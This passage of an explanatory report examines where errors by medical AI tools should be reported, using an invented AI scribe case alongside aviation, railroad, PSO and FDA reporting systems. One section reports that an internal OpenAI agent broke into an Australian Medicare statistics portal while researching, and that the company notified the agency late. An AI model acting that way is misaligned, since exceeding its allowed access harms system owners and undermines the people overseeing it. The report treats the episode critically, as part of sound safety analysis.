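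If the search finds more cases, the vendor should tell each affected hospital which of its notes to check. It should do this before it knows the cause, because a hospital can correct a chart without knowing why the software failed. Hospitals with no confirmed cases may also need a warning, since the search will miss some omissions.

The vendor may be able to fix the problem itself, perhaps by rewriting its instructions to the model or adding a second program that checks every draft against its transcript. If the model still omits allergies, the vendor has to pass the report to the model developer. The vendor could write an imaginary consultation that triggers the same error and send it with the instructions, the settings, the model version and the error rate. The developer could then test the model on this example without receiving the patient's words.

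This hand-over is a weak point because the model developer may blame the vendor's instructions for the error while the vendor blames the model. The clinic has no contract with the model developer and can't easily press it for an answer. The vendor should therefore stay responsible to the clinic until somebody corrects the fault. If the vendor runs its own copy of an open model, a correction by the model developer won't reach the clinic until the vendor installs it.

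Both firms should then add the case to the tests they run before each release, so that a later update doesn't bring the error back. The tests should vary the drug, the accent and the way the patient mentions the allergy. They should also include patients who say they have no allergies, in case the correction makes the scribe record some anyway. If neither firm can remove the fault, the vendor can at least add a reminder to the scribe for doctors to check allergies themselves.

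Finally, the vendor tells the clinic what it found, how many notes were wrong and which version contains the correction. The clinic needs this information to decide whether to use the scribe again. The woman who took the penicillin may also want to know.

### The reporting channels that exist now

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 existing channels for reporting AI flaws. Four of them belong to large model developers, and none of those four was made for clinical errors.

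| Channel | What it accepts | Required fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | 5 | Yes |
| Google, AI vulnerability program | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 | No |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | 4 | No |
| OpenAI, content report form | Safety incidents | 6–9 | No |

Three of the four accept vulnerabilities, security professionals' term for weaknesses that could lead to an incident. HackerOne and Bugcrowd are companies that manage such reports for other firms. The missing allergy fits OpenAI's content report form better, but Longpre and colleagues found no arrangement for sharing that form's reports with other organizations or publishing them.

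OpenAI's rules show why a clinical error can fall outside both its security and safety programs. Its policy for assigning public identification numbers to security flaws excludes hallucinations (content that a model has made up) and directs people to "dedicated channels" for safety problems. In March 2026 the company opened a separate safety bounty. *OpenAI launches safety bug bounty for AI abuse risks* (Tarre, 2026) describes it as covering problems that might not count as ordinary security flaws. But according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*, a flaw qualifies only if an attacker could abuse it to cause material harm and the reporter can reproduce it consistently. If an AI scribe omitted an allergy at random, with no attacker involved, the error would meet neither condition. As early as 2024, OpenAI was directing complaints about its models' behavior to a feedback form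 separate from its security program.

These channels are public. A vendor that pays for a model may also have a support contract and a person to call, and hospitals have contacts at the firms that sell them software. Joyce and colleagues mention the user groups run by Epic, a large maker of electronic health records, as a place where hospitals can learn from one another. Hospitals might find out there that several of them have the same problem, though somebody would still have to save the logs and investigate.

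Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI as a single place to start reporting AI flaws. Anyone can fill in as few as six fields on its website, then download the report or send it to the developers, databases and security organizations they choose. The first questions, which determine the rest of the form, are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could misuse it and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The site handles reports involving such material separately because even possessing the evidence can be illegal. Unlike most security programs, FLARE-AI accepts reports of flaws that don't involve an attacker and haven't yet hurt anyone.

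One possible recipient is CERT/CC, whose staff can review a report, look for the same weakness in other products and arrange disclosure with the firms concerned. That could help when a clinic's vendor blames someone else's model.

FLARE-AI is still largely untested in health care. The researchers consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, none of them a hospital, and security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found. The researchers leave it to future work to determine whether the site leads to more reports or faster corrections. They also say the system doesn't yet fully handle flaws that pass from one firm's model into another's product, and the allergy omission may be such a flaw.

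### Privacy law, deleted recordings and contracts

The recording that would best explain the omission contains a patient's conversation with her doctor. HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, allows a hospital to share patient information with a vendor that works on its behalf if they have signed a contract that protects the information. If the vendor wants to pass it on to the model developer, the two firms generally need a similar contract. Removing the patient's name from the recording isn't enough to make it anonymous, because HIPAA treats a voice print as an identifier.

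An imaginary consultation avoids this problem only if it triggers the same error. If the scribe failed because of the woman's accent or because someone coughed as she said "penicillin", the model developer's engineers may need the real audio. The vendor could let them examine it on its own system instead of sending a copy, but they would still need permission.

Deleting recordings quickly protects patients from leaks but destroys evidence. Suppose a vendor deletes audio after three days. In the near miss, the doctor notices the missing allergy immediately, and the vendor can save the file. In the adverse event, the woman doesn't react to penicillin until a week after the consultation, when the recording has already been deleted. The most serious errors may therefore leave the least evidence, because harm can take time to appear. The vendor could keep the transcript longer than the audio,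 which would show whether the language model dropped the allergy but not whether the speech software transcribed it incorrectly. Keeping both for months would help investigators but leave more patient data exposed to theft.

Contracts can weaken the developer's reasons to act. In a hold-harmless clause, the hospital agrees not to make the vendor pay for certain losses, sometimes including losses the product caused. If the hospital bears the cost of a missed allergy, the vendor saves less money by preventing the next one. Vendors can reply that they don't control how carefully doctors read the notes, and that a firm exposed to every lawsuit would charge more or leave the market. Both arguments have some force, but they don't require the clause to cover faults the vendor already knows about.

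Other contract terms restrict what a hospital may say about a product. A ban on disclosure may let the hospital complain to the vendor but not warn anyone else, so the vendor alone decides whether other customers find out. A US rule issued in 2020 limits such terms for firms whose health records software is federally certified. These firms may restrict some communications, such as to protect intellectual property, but they may not stop a customer from reporting hazards to government agencies, accreditation bodies or PSOs. The rule may not cover a firm that sells only an uncertified scribe.

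Before buying, hospitals can ask for a contract that sets a time limit for acknowledging safety reports, requires the vendor to save logs on request and allows the hospital to warn others. Joyce and colleagues advise hospitals to favor vendors willing to be open about known risks and safety problems. A large hospital system may get these terms, but a small clinic will probably have to accept the standard contract.

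### Google and the "basilar ganglia"

Reporting to the developer also means asking a firm to judge its own product. In May 2024 Google introduced Med-Gemini, a group of medical AI models, in a research paper and a blog post. In one example, the AI found an old stroke in a patient's "basilar ganglia", a body part that does not exist. The model had apparently combined the basal ganglia, a region deep in the brain, with the basilar artery, which supplies blood to the brainstem.

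Bryan Moore, a neurologist, noticed the error and reported it to Google on LinkedIn and to the paper's authors. The Verge found that Google changed the term in the blog post without acknowledging the error, while employees told Moore it was a typo. After he complained publicly, Google restored the model's original words and wrote in a caption that Med-Gemini had learned a common transcription mistake from its training data and that the meaning of the report was unchanged. More than a year after Moore's report, the paper still contained the error.

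Google had a reasonable argument that the error was minor. The AI had spotted something that radiologists had missed, and a specialist might well guess which region it meant. No patient was involved, so by the definition used here the error may have been benign. Maulin Shah, chief medical information officer at the hospital system Providence, still considered the error dangerous, because doctors grow used to AI text that is usually right and stop checking it.

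The first edit is more troubling than the disagreement over severity. It replaced the AI's words with correct ones in a demonstration of what the AI could do, so a reader would have thought the model had got the term right. It also did nothing to fix the model. Google's later explanation was more useful, because a mistake learned from training data could appear again in other reports. A scribe vendor that corrected the invented patient's chart without looking for the cause would repeat the mistake of that first edit, with more at stake.

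A developer could reduce this conflict of interest by letting outside clinicians rate the severity of reported errors and by keeping the original output with every correction. The deadline in security disclosure has a similar purpose, since the vendor knows that the reporter can eventually publish her own account.

### OpenAI's late warning to Australia

Developers sometimes discover a problem before the people it affects, and then they have a duty to report it to those people. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, an AI system that can carry out tasks on a computer, was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. This was a security breach, not a clinical error, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. It is relevant here only because of how long the company took to tell anyone.

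The dates of the breach and the response come from emails and text messages that Katy Gallagher, Australia's minister for government services, released after a senator's request. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent entered the portal early on June 19, Australian time, and OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on September 10, nearly twelve weeks after the breach and 29 days after OpenAI's internal record. The email went to a public inbox for security tips, and staff first saw it the next afternoon. The agency confirmed the flaw on September 15 and took the portal offline that evening.

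At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said it had since learned that it was better to warn people with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reported that the company promised to notify affected parties immediately in future and send them regular updates.

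A scribe vendor that found missing allergies in its logs would have the same reason to wait, and its customers would be no more able to discover the pattern themselves. Waiting has some justification, because a false alarm could send staff through thousands of charts for nothing, and after a few of those they might ignore the next warning. But the vendor can say what it has confirmed and what it is still checking, and a hospital can start with the patients who are about to receive antibiotics. The hospital should give the vendor the name of someone who will read the message that day.

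Searching old records can be expensive. OpenAI said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day searching about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, and it has notified more than 100 organizations. A scribe vendor looking for one kind of omission would probably need far less computing power, but it would need to have kept the records.

### People who ask a chatbot at home

Many people ask chatbots medical questions without involving a hospital. Suppose the woman with the penicillin allergy has a sore throat and finds some old amoxicillin in a cupboard. She tells a chatbot about her allergy and asks whether she can take the pills. The chatbot says yes, although amoxicillin is a type of penicillin.

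If she takes the pills and her throat swells, the developer has the conversation but doesn't know what happened next. The emergency doctor who treats her may never hear about the chatbot. Nobody reviews the event unless she connects the reaction to the chatbot and tells someone. If she decides not to take the pills, there is no medical record of the error.

The argument for reporting to the developer is strongest here, because there may be no hospital to report to. The firm that runs the chatbot often trained the model too, in which case the report doesn't have to pass between companies. But the developer also has to do work that a hospital would otherwise do. If someone reports a dangerous answer, the developer should first tell them to get medical help if they have followed the advice, and only then ask for technical details.

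A home user's report is also likely to be much less complete than a hospital's. If she only clicks a thumbs-down button, the developer can't tell whether the answer was dangerous or just too long. She may not know which model she used, though the developer can look that up if it still has the conversation. A form made for security researchers would probably confuse her. FLARE-AI is open to anyone and requires little information, but she would have to know it exists. Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers were unaware of the existing channels, so a patient is even less likely to find one. A visible option to report a health risk beside the answer would help, especially if it saved the conversation automatically.

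The developer could then search for other people who had received the same wrong answer about amoxicillin and warn them through their accounts. It couldn't reach anyone who had used the chatbot without signing in. It would also have to search private conversations about health, which HIPAA generally doesn't protect when people have them with a consumer chatbot. An automated search would expose fewer of these conversations to employees, though some users might object even to that. The developer should tell people before they use the chatbot whether it searches conversations for safety problems and how long it keeps them.

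## The case for an independent, confidential reporting body

Hospitals and vendors may both have an interest in blaming the user for an AI error. Supporters of an independent body think people will report more often, and more honestly, to an organization that has no such interest and cannot punish them.

Such a body could also notice when products from different vendors share a fault, because it would collect reports about all of them. Several competing ambient scribes may run on the same model, for example, and no vendor sees the complaints about its rivals' products.

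Supporters usually point to aviation, where American pilots have sent confidential reports to NASA, the US space agency, since 1976.

### Why pilots report to NASA

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control as they approached Dulles Airport, near Washington. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) explains that there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

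The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a voluntary reporting program in 1975. But the FAA can fine pilots and suspend their certificates, so a pilot who had broken a rule had good reason not to report it. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency decided that it would learn more if NASA received and analyzed the reports. NASA knew about aviation but didn't enforce the rules or investigate accidents. The FAA paid for NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in April 1976.

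The FAA promises not to ask NASA for anything that could identify the people in a report. It also promises not to use reports to punish anyone, except reports about crimes or accidents. It says NASA has never breached the system's confidentiality.

The FAA may still hear about a violation from someone else and open a case. It can then find that the pilot broke the rule, but it won't fine her or suspend her certificate if she can prove that she reported the violation to NASA within ten days of when it happened, or of when she knew or should have known about it. The violation must have been unintentional, and it can't have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. She also loses the protection if the FAA has found her in violation during the previous five years.

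That last condition addresses a common objection to confidential reporting. The Rail Passengers Association, an advocacy group that supports a similar system for railroads, says railroad companies argued that the system would protect "repeat offenders" but never produced an example. In aviation, a pilot with a recent violation can still file a report but can't use it to avoid a penalty.

### What happens to a pilot's report

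According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days and decide how to process it. The staff are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. They leave the names on reports of crimes, which go to the Justice Department and the FAA, and on reports of accidents, which go to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA.

For other reports, the analysts combine accounts of the same event and choose which ones need detailed study. They may telephone the pilot to clear up something she wrote. NASA then removes everything that could identify her and returns the top strip of the form, which carries her name and the date NASA received it. She keeps the strip as proof that she met the ten-day deadline. NASA keeps no copy of the strip and eventually destroys the original report. The anonymous version can go into a database that anyone can search.

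If a report describes a hazard, NASA can send an alert, also without names, to an organization that can act on it. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles International Airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots might miss in bad weather. After another, the FAA found that two of its charts showed different directions for waiting planes to circle, and arranged a correction.

NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, though it received 8,846 in February 2026. Since 1976, it has received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. Reports that don't lead to an alert may still contribute to research or appear in NASA's monthly newsletter.

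These numbers show that aviation workers use the system, but they don't show why. Pilots filed 69% of the February reports, and they have certificates they could lose, so the immunity may matter as much as the confidentiality. NASA also concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the reports have prevented.

The FAA considers the reports in the database very useful for finding hazards but generally unsuitable for measuring trends. Most reports are unverified, because NASA investigates them only as part of the alert process, and many events are never reported. The same would be true of reports about AI errors. If complaints about an AI scribe doubled in a month, the scribe might have become worse, or more doctors might have learned from a newsletter where to complain.

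### Close calls on American railroads

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) modeled its Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) on the aviation system. A close call is an unsafe event or condition that could have led to something more serious. NASA receives these reports too, more than 30,000 since 2011. Under most agreements, a worker must file within 48 hours or three business days to avoid discipline by the railroad and enforcement by the FRA.

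Unlike the aviation system, C3RS sends reports back to the worker's own railroad. NASA first removes the names, and then a peer review team at the railroad, with members from labor, management and the FRA, looks for causes and recommends corrections. Hospital staff could similarly report to an outside body, which would return an anonymous account to people who know how the clinic works. This would keep much of the local knowledge that makes hospital review attractive.

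Unlike ASRS, C3RS has also been evaluated for changes in accidents. Ranney, Davey and colleagues (2019), in *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation*, followed two freight and two passenger railroads for five years each. Their quasi-experimental design measured safety over time and across sites but did not assign railroads to the program at random. They also interviewed participants and surveyed workers about safety culture.

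| Site | Derailments counted | Change | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Those due to human factors | Down 41% | Yes |
| 2 | Those caused by trains running through misaligned switches | 30% lower in months of high use | Yes |
| 3 | All derailments in rail yards | Down 20% | No |
| 4 | All derailments | Down 32%, but down 40% in areas without the program | The fall was, but the evaluators found no effect from C3RS |

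At Site 4, derailments fell by almost a third in the areas with C3RS, but they fell even more where nobody was using it. Without that comparison, the evaluators might have credited the program. At Site 3, they compared only the years before and after the program started, so a similar outside cause could explain the decline. The Site 2 comparison has a similar weakness because most of the low-use months came before the program. The results are encouraging, but they don't prove that confidential reports prevented derailments. One of the five authors also worked for the FRA, which was running the program.

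Site 4 had more than three times as many reports per eligible worker as any other site. Workers there distrusted management, and some treated a report as a way to escape punishment, so they left out details the review team needed. Labor representatives didn't help carry out the corrections. Ranney and colleagues concluded that the detail in reports matters more than the number of reports. A health care body that offered immunity for AI errors could have the same problem if doctors filed one-line reports to protect themselves.

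Both freight railroads in the trial later withdrew, while the two passenger railroads stayed. GAO's *Federal Railroad Administration* (2022), a review by Congress's audit office, found that only 23 of nearly 800 US railroads were taking part as of August 2022.

The largest freight railroads promised in 2023 to join the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS). One of them tried it with engineers and conductors at three terminals, but the Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) found that many employees doubted the promises of confidentiality and protection from discipline. The reports employees submitted often contained too little detail. The trial was due to last only twelve months, and the railroad had ended earlier safety programs after a year, so workers had some reason to wait and see. A hospital that announces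 confidential reporting shouldn't expect many honest reports in the first month.

Each terminal in this trial had its own review team. One team discovered a hazard from outdated terminology and corrected it locally. When the evaluators asked, the team agreed that other terminals probably had the same problem, but it hadn't recommended a wider correction. The airline that failed to warn TWA's pilots had made a similar omission fifty years earlier, but in the trial everyone involved worked for the same company.

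### One failure in 20,000 notes

An invented example shows how much a hospital can miss by looking only at its own reports. Suppose an ambient scribe omits a spoken allergy from one note in 20,000, and doctors report one in ten of these omissions. A hospital that writes 5,000 notes a week will have one omission about every four weeks (5,000 ÷ 20,000 = 0.25 a week) and receive one report about every 40 weeks.

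Now suppose 100 hospitals of this size report to the same body. Together they have 25 omissions and file 2.5 reports a week.

| | One hospital | 100 hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Notes a week | 5,000 | 500,000 |
| Omitted allergies a week | 0.25 | 25 |
| Reports a week | 0.025 | 2.5 |
| Average time to collect five reports | 200 weeks | 2 weeks |

The single hospital would need almost four years to collect five reports, and the vendor would probably have changed the software several times by then. If the vendor releases a new version every 13 weeks, the hospital has only about a 28% chance of receiving at least one report about a given version. The shared body would expect about 32 reports about each version.

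Even if confidentiality persuaded the hospital's doctors to report every omission they now keep to themselves, the hospital would still learn of only one every four weeks. For rare failures, pooling reports across hospitals can therefore help more than getting doctors to report more openly.

A vendor with 100 customers could do the same calculation. The independent body has an advantage if the 100 hospitals are divided equally among four vendors whose scribes use the same speech model. Each vendor would receive a report about every 11 days and might assume that its own product was at fault. The independent body would receive all the reports and could look for what the four products had in common.

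The reporting body would still have to find the relevant reports. If each hospital also filed ten reports a week about other AI problems, the 2.5 allergy reports would be among about 1,000 others. Analysts could miss them if one doctor wrote "missing allergy", another wrote "wrong note" and a third described only the patient's reaction. NASA's analysts deal with this by coding detailed reports using a standard list of categories, and a health care body would need to do something similar.

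### How Patient Safety Organizations work

American hospitals can already report confidentially to patient safety organizations (PSOs). Congress created these bodies in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, largely because hospitals feared that lawyers would use internal safety reviews against them. A hospital contracts with a PSO and sends it information about safety events. The PSO analyzes reports from several hospitals and advises them on preventing similar events.

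The law protects "patient safety work product", which includes reports and analyses that a hospital prepares for a PSO. In general, a patient's lawyer can't obtain this material or use it in court, and a licensing board can't use it to discipline a doctor. There are exceptions, including for some criminal cases after a judge has examined the material privately. The law also forbids hospitals from punishing employees for reporting in good faith.

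The privilege covers the hospital's analysis but not the underlying facts. It doesn't protect the patient's medical record, billing records or other original documents, and a hospital can't hide a document by sending a copy to a PSO. In the penicillin case, the woman's lawyer could still obtain the signed note that left out the allergy and question the doctor who signed it. The lawyer generally couldn't obtain the hospital's report to the PSO about how the doctor missed the omission.

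PSOs therefore offer a doctor less protection than NASA offers a pilot. Filing a report can save a pilot from a fine or suspension, but it doesn't give a doctor immunity for the error she describes. The doctor also normally reports to her hospital, which decides what to send to the PSO. The law protects her from retaliation for reporting, but her employer still knows who she is. If an independent body's main advantage is that staff will trust it more than their employer, a PSO that receives reports only through the employer loses much of that advantage.

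The privilege can also make it harder to get an error corrected. The law lets a hospital share protected material about an FDA-regulated product with the FDA or the manufacturer, but many AI scribes fall outside the FDA's authority. The hospital can avoid the problem by writing a separate account for the vendor from the original records. It should do this before its staff put everything they know into a document they can't freely share.

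### Where a hospital can send an AI report

In September 2025, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group that develops standards for health care AI, issued guidance titled *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*. The fifth of its seven elements is voluntary, "blinded" reporting of AI safety events, meaning reports that don't reveal the hospital or the patient. The two groups ask hospitals to send these reports to an independent organization that can share the lessons with others.

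The guidance recommends that hospitals use an existing system, if one will do, instead of building a new one. They should record AI events in their ordinary incident systems, send anonymous details through a PSO or another channel where appropriate, and use the FDA's procedures for regulated devices. The guidance separately recommends having a way to report problems to hospital leaders and vendors.

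It also mentions the Joint Commission's process for serious events. That process is less independent than NASA's, because the Joint Commission decides whether hospitals keep their accreditation. A hospital might reasonably hesitate to tell its accreditor that it had used a faulty tool for months.

Part of the guidance's argument for voluntary reporting is that it avoids "stifling regulatory burden". Hospitals and AI firms have an obvious interest in the conclusion that reporting should be voluntary, and it doesn't follow from the aviation example. NASA's reporting system is voluntary, but a powerful regulator also oversees airlines and pilots.

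In 2026 the Joint Commission added a voluntary certification for hospitals that use AI responsibly. It doesn't certify the AI products themselves. According to the trade magazine 24x7, the standards cover five areas: governance, data management, reducing risk and bias, monitoring, and transparency and training. External reporting had its own heading in the 2025 guidance but isn't one of these five areas, though the monitoring standards may include it. Patients therefore can't tell from the certificate alone whether a hospital shares its AI errors with anyone.

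The 2025 guidance cited CHAI's own Health AI Registry as an example of voluntary reporting but still described it as "upcoming". A hospital should confirm that the registry accepts reports of safety events before including it in a reporting plan.

ECRI's Problem Reporting Network is more established. The nonprofit has used it to collect reports about medical devices since 1972 and extended it to AI in August 2026. The network is free and confidential. ECRI says its clinical and engineering experts assess and investigate every submission, then tell the person who sent it what they found. NASA, by contrast, doesn't verify most of the reports it receives.

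If ECRI finds a safety risk, it issues a hazard report to manufacturers, health care providers and regulators, with advice on how to reduce the risk. In the invented case, a warning could reach the scribe's vendor and other clinics that use it. ECRI also runs a PSO with the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, and that PSO has collected more than 8 million reports of safety events. The PSO is separate from the Problem Reporting Network, so a report to the network may not have the PSO's legal privilege. ECRI encourages hospitals to use PSOs and any required government channels as well.

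The American College of Radiology's registry, Assess-AI, compares the results of AI image readers with radiologists' reports, so it doesn't depend on anybody noticing an error. If an AI tool finds bleeding in a brain scan and the radiologist doesn't, the registry records a disagreement. It also records agreements, so it can calculate how often the two differ and compare one hospital with others. A body that receives only complaints can't calculate that rate because it doesn't know how many times the AI was used.

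A disagreement isn't necessarily an AI error, though, because the radiologist may be wrong. If the radiologist accepts the AI's mistake, the two will agree and the registry may record a success. The method also requires a second opinion to compare with the AI's result. There usually isn't one for an ambient scribe, because the doctor edits the scribe's draft instead of writing her own note.

### What to remove from a report

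Stronger protections for reporters may make their reports less useful. According to the FAA, NASA's database records left out the make and model of the aircraft until 1995. A safety engineer could have read about a confusing cockpit display without learning which plane had it. An AI report that left out the name of the product would have the same problem.

The body should therefore remove the names of the patient, the staff and usually the hospital, but keep the product, its version and the approximate date. If only two hospitals use a tool, people may still guess the hospital from the tool's name. In that case, the body could leave the tool's name out of the published version and give it to the vendor with the hospital's permission.

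Staff at a small clinic are harder to protect, because their colleagues may recognize the event even without names. Multer, Safar and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System*, found this problem at small railroads. The Federal Railroad Administration's *C3RS Demonstration with SLSI Serving in the Role of the Peer Review* (2024) describes one possible solution, a trial for railroads with very few employees in which an outside safety institute analyzes their events and shares the results with all of them in a newsletter. Small clinics could share a review team in the same way, which would also help those without anyone qualified to investigate.

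NASA's practice of returning the reporter's name has another disadvantage in health care. If an analyst realized after returning the name that the woman's penicillin allergy might still be missing from her chart, the analyst would have no way to warn the clinic. A health care body should keep the reporter's contact details until it has confirmed that the patient is safe. It could store them separately from the report and delete them afterward.

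The clinic also can't wait for the independent body before asking the vendor to save its files. A first reading within five working days, as at NASA, would be too late if the vendor deletes audio after three. The vendor will know from the request which clinic has complained, but the clinic doesn't have to say which doctor signed the note.

### Several bodies and no power to order a fix

NASA's system works partly because nearly everyone in American aviation sends reports to the same place. Health care has many PSOs, as well as ECRI's network, the radiology registry and perhaps CHAI's. If the 100 hospitals in the pooling example divided their reports equally among five bodies, each body would receive one allergy report every two weeks instead of the five that a single body would get. Each might take much longer to see a pattern, or might dismiss its few reports as careless note-taking.

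The bodies could share anonymous reports with one another, and AHRQ's Common Formats give PSOs a standard way to describe events. This will help only if hospitals record which AI tool was involved. Hospitals could also send the same report to more than one place without writing it twice, just as NASA lets aviation organizations transfer copies directly from their own reporting systems. But five copies of one report could look like five omissions unless the bodies can match them after removing the names.

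An independent body cannot make anyone act, however much it shares. NASA says it has no direct authority to correct safety problems and depends on the cooperation of others. It can, however, alert the FAA, which can change a procedure or order an airline to do so. The railroad system relies on each company to accept its review team's advice. Multer and colleagues classified only 15.5% of the corrections that railroads reported as engineering changes, and 43.5% as administrative or organizational.

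Hospitals would probably respond to AI alerts similarly, since they can change their own procedures but usually not the scribe. ECRI can recommend a change to the vendor and warn its customers if the vendor refuses. That may be enough if hospitals are willing to cancel their contracts. If they aren't, the vendor can leave the software as it is, because no agency can order a correction to a scribe outside the FDA's authority the way the FAA can in aviation.

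## The case for reporting to a government regulator

A government regulator can require a firm to report an error and correct the product, which ECRI and NASA can't do. Supporters of this route worry that a vendor may otherwise keep quiet, because telling customers that its ambient scribe has been omitting allergies, for example, risks losing them. A legal duty to report, with a penalty for failing to do so, gives the vendor a reason to disclose the error.

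In the United States, the FDA can order the recall of a medical device that is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death. Manufacturers start most recalls themselves, knowing that the agency could order one. A software recall often means installing a correction, so hospitals may not have to return anything.

Even products tested before they go on sale need reports afterward. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* describes research in the medical journal JAMA on high-risk therapeutic devices approved over the last decade. More than a third later had serious recalls, and the recalled devices had no consistent features that might have identified them in advance. That proportion doesn't apply to AI tools, most of which are in lower-risk classes, but those tools also get a lighter review before sale.

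### How regulators monitor drugs

The precedent for this approach is drug safety monitoring. A trial with a few thousand patients will probably miss a reaction that affects one person in 50,000, so regulators keep collecting reports after they approve a drug. In the United States, a manufacturer that learns of a serious and unexpected reaction to its drug must tell the FDA within 15 calendar days. Doctors and patients can also report reactions, but federal law generally doesn't require them to.

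A single report rarely proves anything. A patient who develops liver failure after taking a new drug might have had hepatitis already. The regulator often doesn't know how many people took the drug either, so it can't calculate how often the reaction occurs. Instead, analysts check whether liver failure makes up an unusually large share of the reports about this drug. A common measure is the reporting odds ratio. Here is an invented example:

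| | Reports of liver failure | Reports of other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| New drug | a = 30 | b = 970 |
| All other drugs | c = 1,000 | d = 98,000 |

Reporting odds ratio = (a ÷ b) ÷ (c ÷ d) = (a × d) ÷ (b × c)

= (30 × 98,000) ÷ (970 × 1,000) ≈ 3.0

The odds that a report concerns liver failure are about three times as high for the new drug as for the others. A small number of reports can produce a high ratio by chance, so analysts also calculate a 95% confidence interval:

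exp[ln(ratio) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)]

In this example, the interval runs from about 2.1 to 4.4. Under one common rule, a result is a signal if there are at least three reports and the lower end of the interval is above 1, so liver failure would be a signal for this drug.

A signal gives the regulator a reason to investigate. US law requires the FDA to screen its drug reports every two weeks and publish a list of potential signals every quarter. According to the FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*, listing a drug doesn't mean the agency has concluded that it causes the reported problem. If further evaluation supports the link, the FDA may change the drug's label, require a program to manage the risk, or gather more data.

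Analysts could use the same calculation for AI scribes by replacing the drug with a product and liver failure with a missing allergy. They wouldn't need to know how many notes each scribe had written, which vendors may not disclose. But the result depends on what else people report. Suppose the table described a scribe, and its users also sent in 3,000 reports of misspelled names. Then b would rise from 970 to 3,970 and the ratio would fall to about 0.74, even though the scribe had omitted the same number of allergies.

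### What US device law requires

The FDA has required manufacturers to report device problems since 1984, and FDA records show that Congress extended the duty to hospitals in 1990. The current rules are in Part 803 of Title 21 of the federal regulations. FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* sets out the main deadlines:

| Who reports | What they report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
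| Hospital | A death that a device may have caused or contributed to | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital | A serious injury that a device may have caused or contributed to | Manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |
| Hospital | A summary of the year's reports | FDA | January 1 |
| Manufacturer | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | FDA | 30 calendar days |
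| Manufacturer | An event that calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial public harm, or one the FDA has designated | FDA | 5 working days |

Suppose the scribe in the penicillin case were a medical device, its vendor were the manufacturer, and the woman's consultation took place at a hospital. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021) defines a serious injury as one that threatens life, causes permanent damage, or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage, so a closing throat would qualify. The vendor couldn't avoid reporting by arguing that the doctor should have noticed the missing allergy, because the definition of "caused or contributed" includes user error.

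The hospital would have ten working days to tell the vendor. The vendor would then have 30 calendar days to tell the FDA, so the agency might not hear about the reaction until about 44 days after the hospital did. Under eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, those 30 days run from the day the firm receives the information "from any source", so a telephone call from the patient would count even if the hospital reported nothing.

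According to FindLaw's *If I am a user facility, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, the hospital must report what its own documents show and what it can learn through reasonable follow-up inside the hospital. It wouldn't have to find out why the scribe failed, which makes the duty more manageable for a hospital without AI experts. Filing a report also isn't an admission by the firm or hospital that the device caused the injury.

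If the doctor had caught the omission before signing, the hospital would have no duty to report it, because only manufacturers and importers must report malfunctions. The vendor would have to tell the FDA if a recurrence would be likely to cause a serious injury, but it might never learn of the fault. If the doctor chose to email the vendor, that could lead to a mandatory report, because manufacturers must evaluate every complaint they receive to decide whether it describes an event they have to report.

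The definition of a malfunction is harder to apply to AI. The regulation defines a malfunction as a device's failure to meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. If the label on an AI image reader says that it finds 95% of tumors, the manufacturer could argue that a missed tumor is among the other 5% and not a malfunction. The manufacturer would still have to report a death or serious injury to which the miss may have contributed, but it could use this argument to justify not reporting a miss that a radiologist caught.

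The rules also exclude physicians' offices, including group practices. If the clinic in the invented case was legally a physician's office, it would have no duty to report the woman's reaction even if the scribe were a device.

### The FDA's databases

The FDA publishes device reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). It first removes trade secrets, private medical information, and the identities of the reporter and the hospital. FDA's *MDR Data Files* puts the number of reports at more than two million a year.

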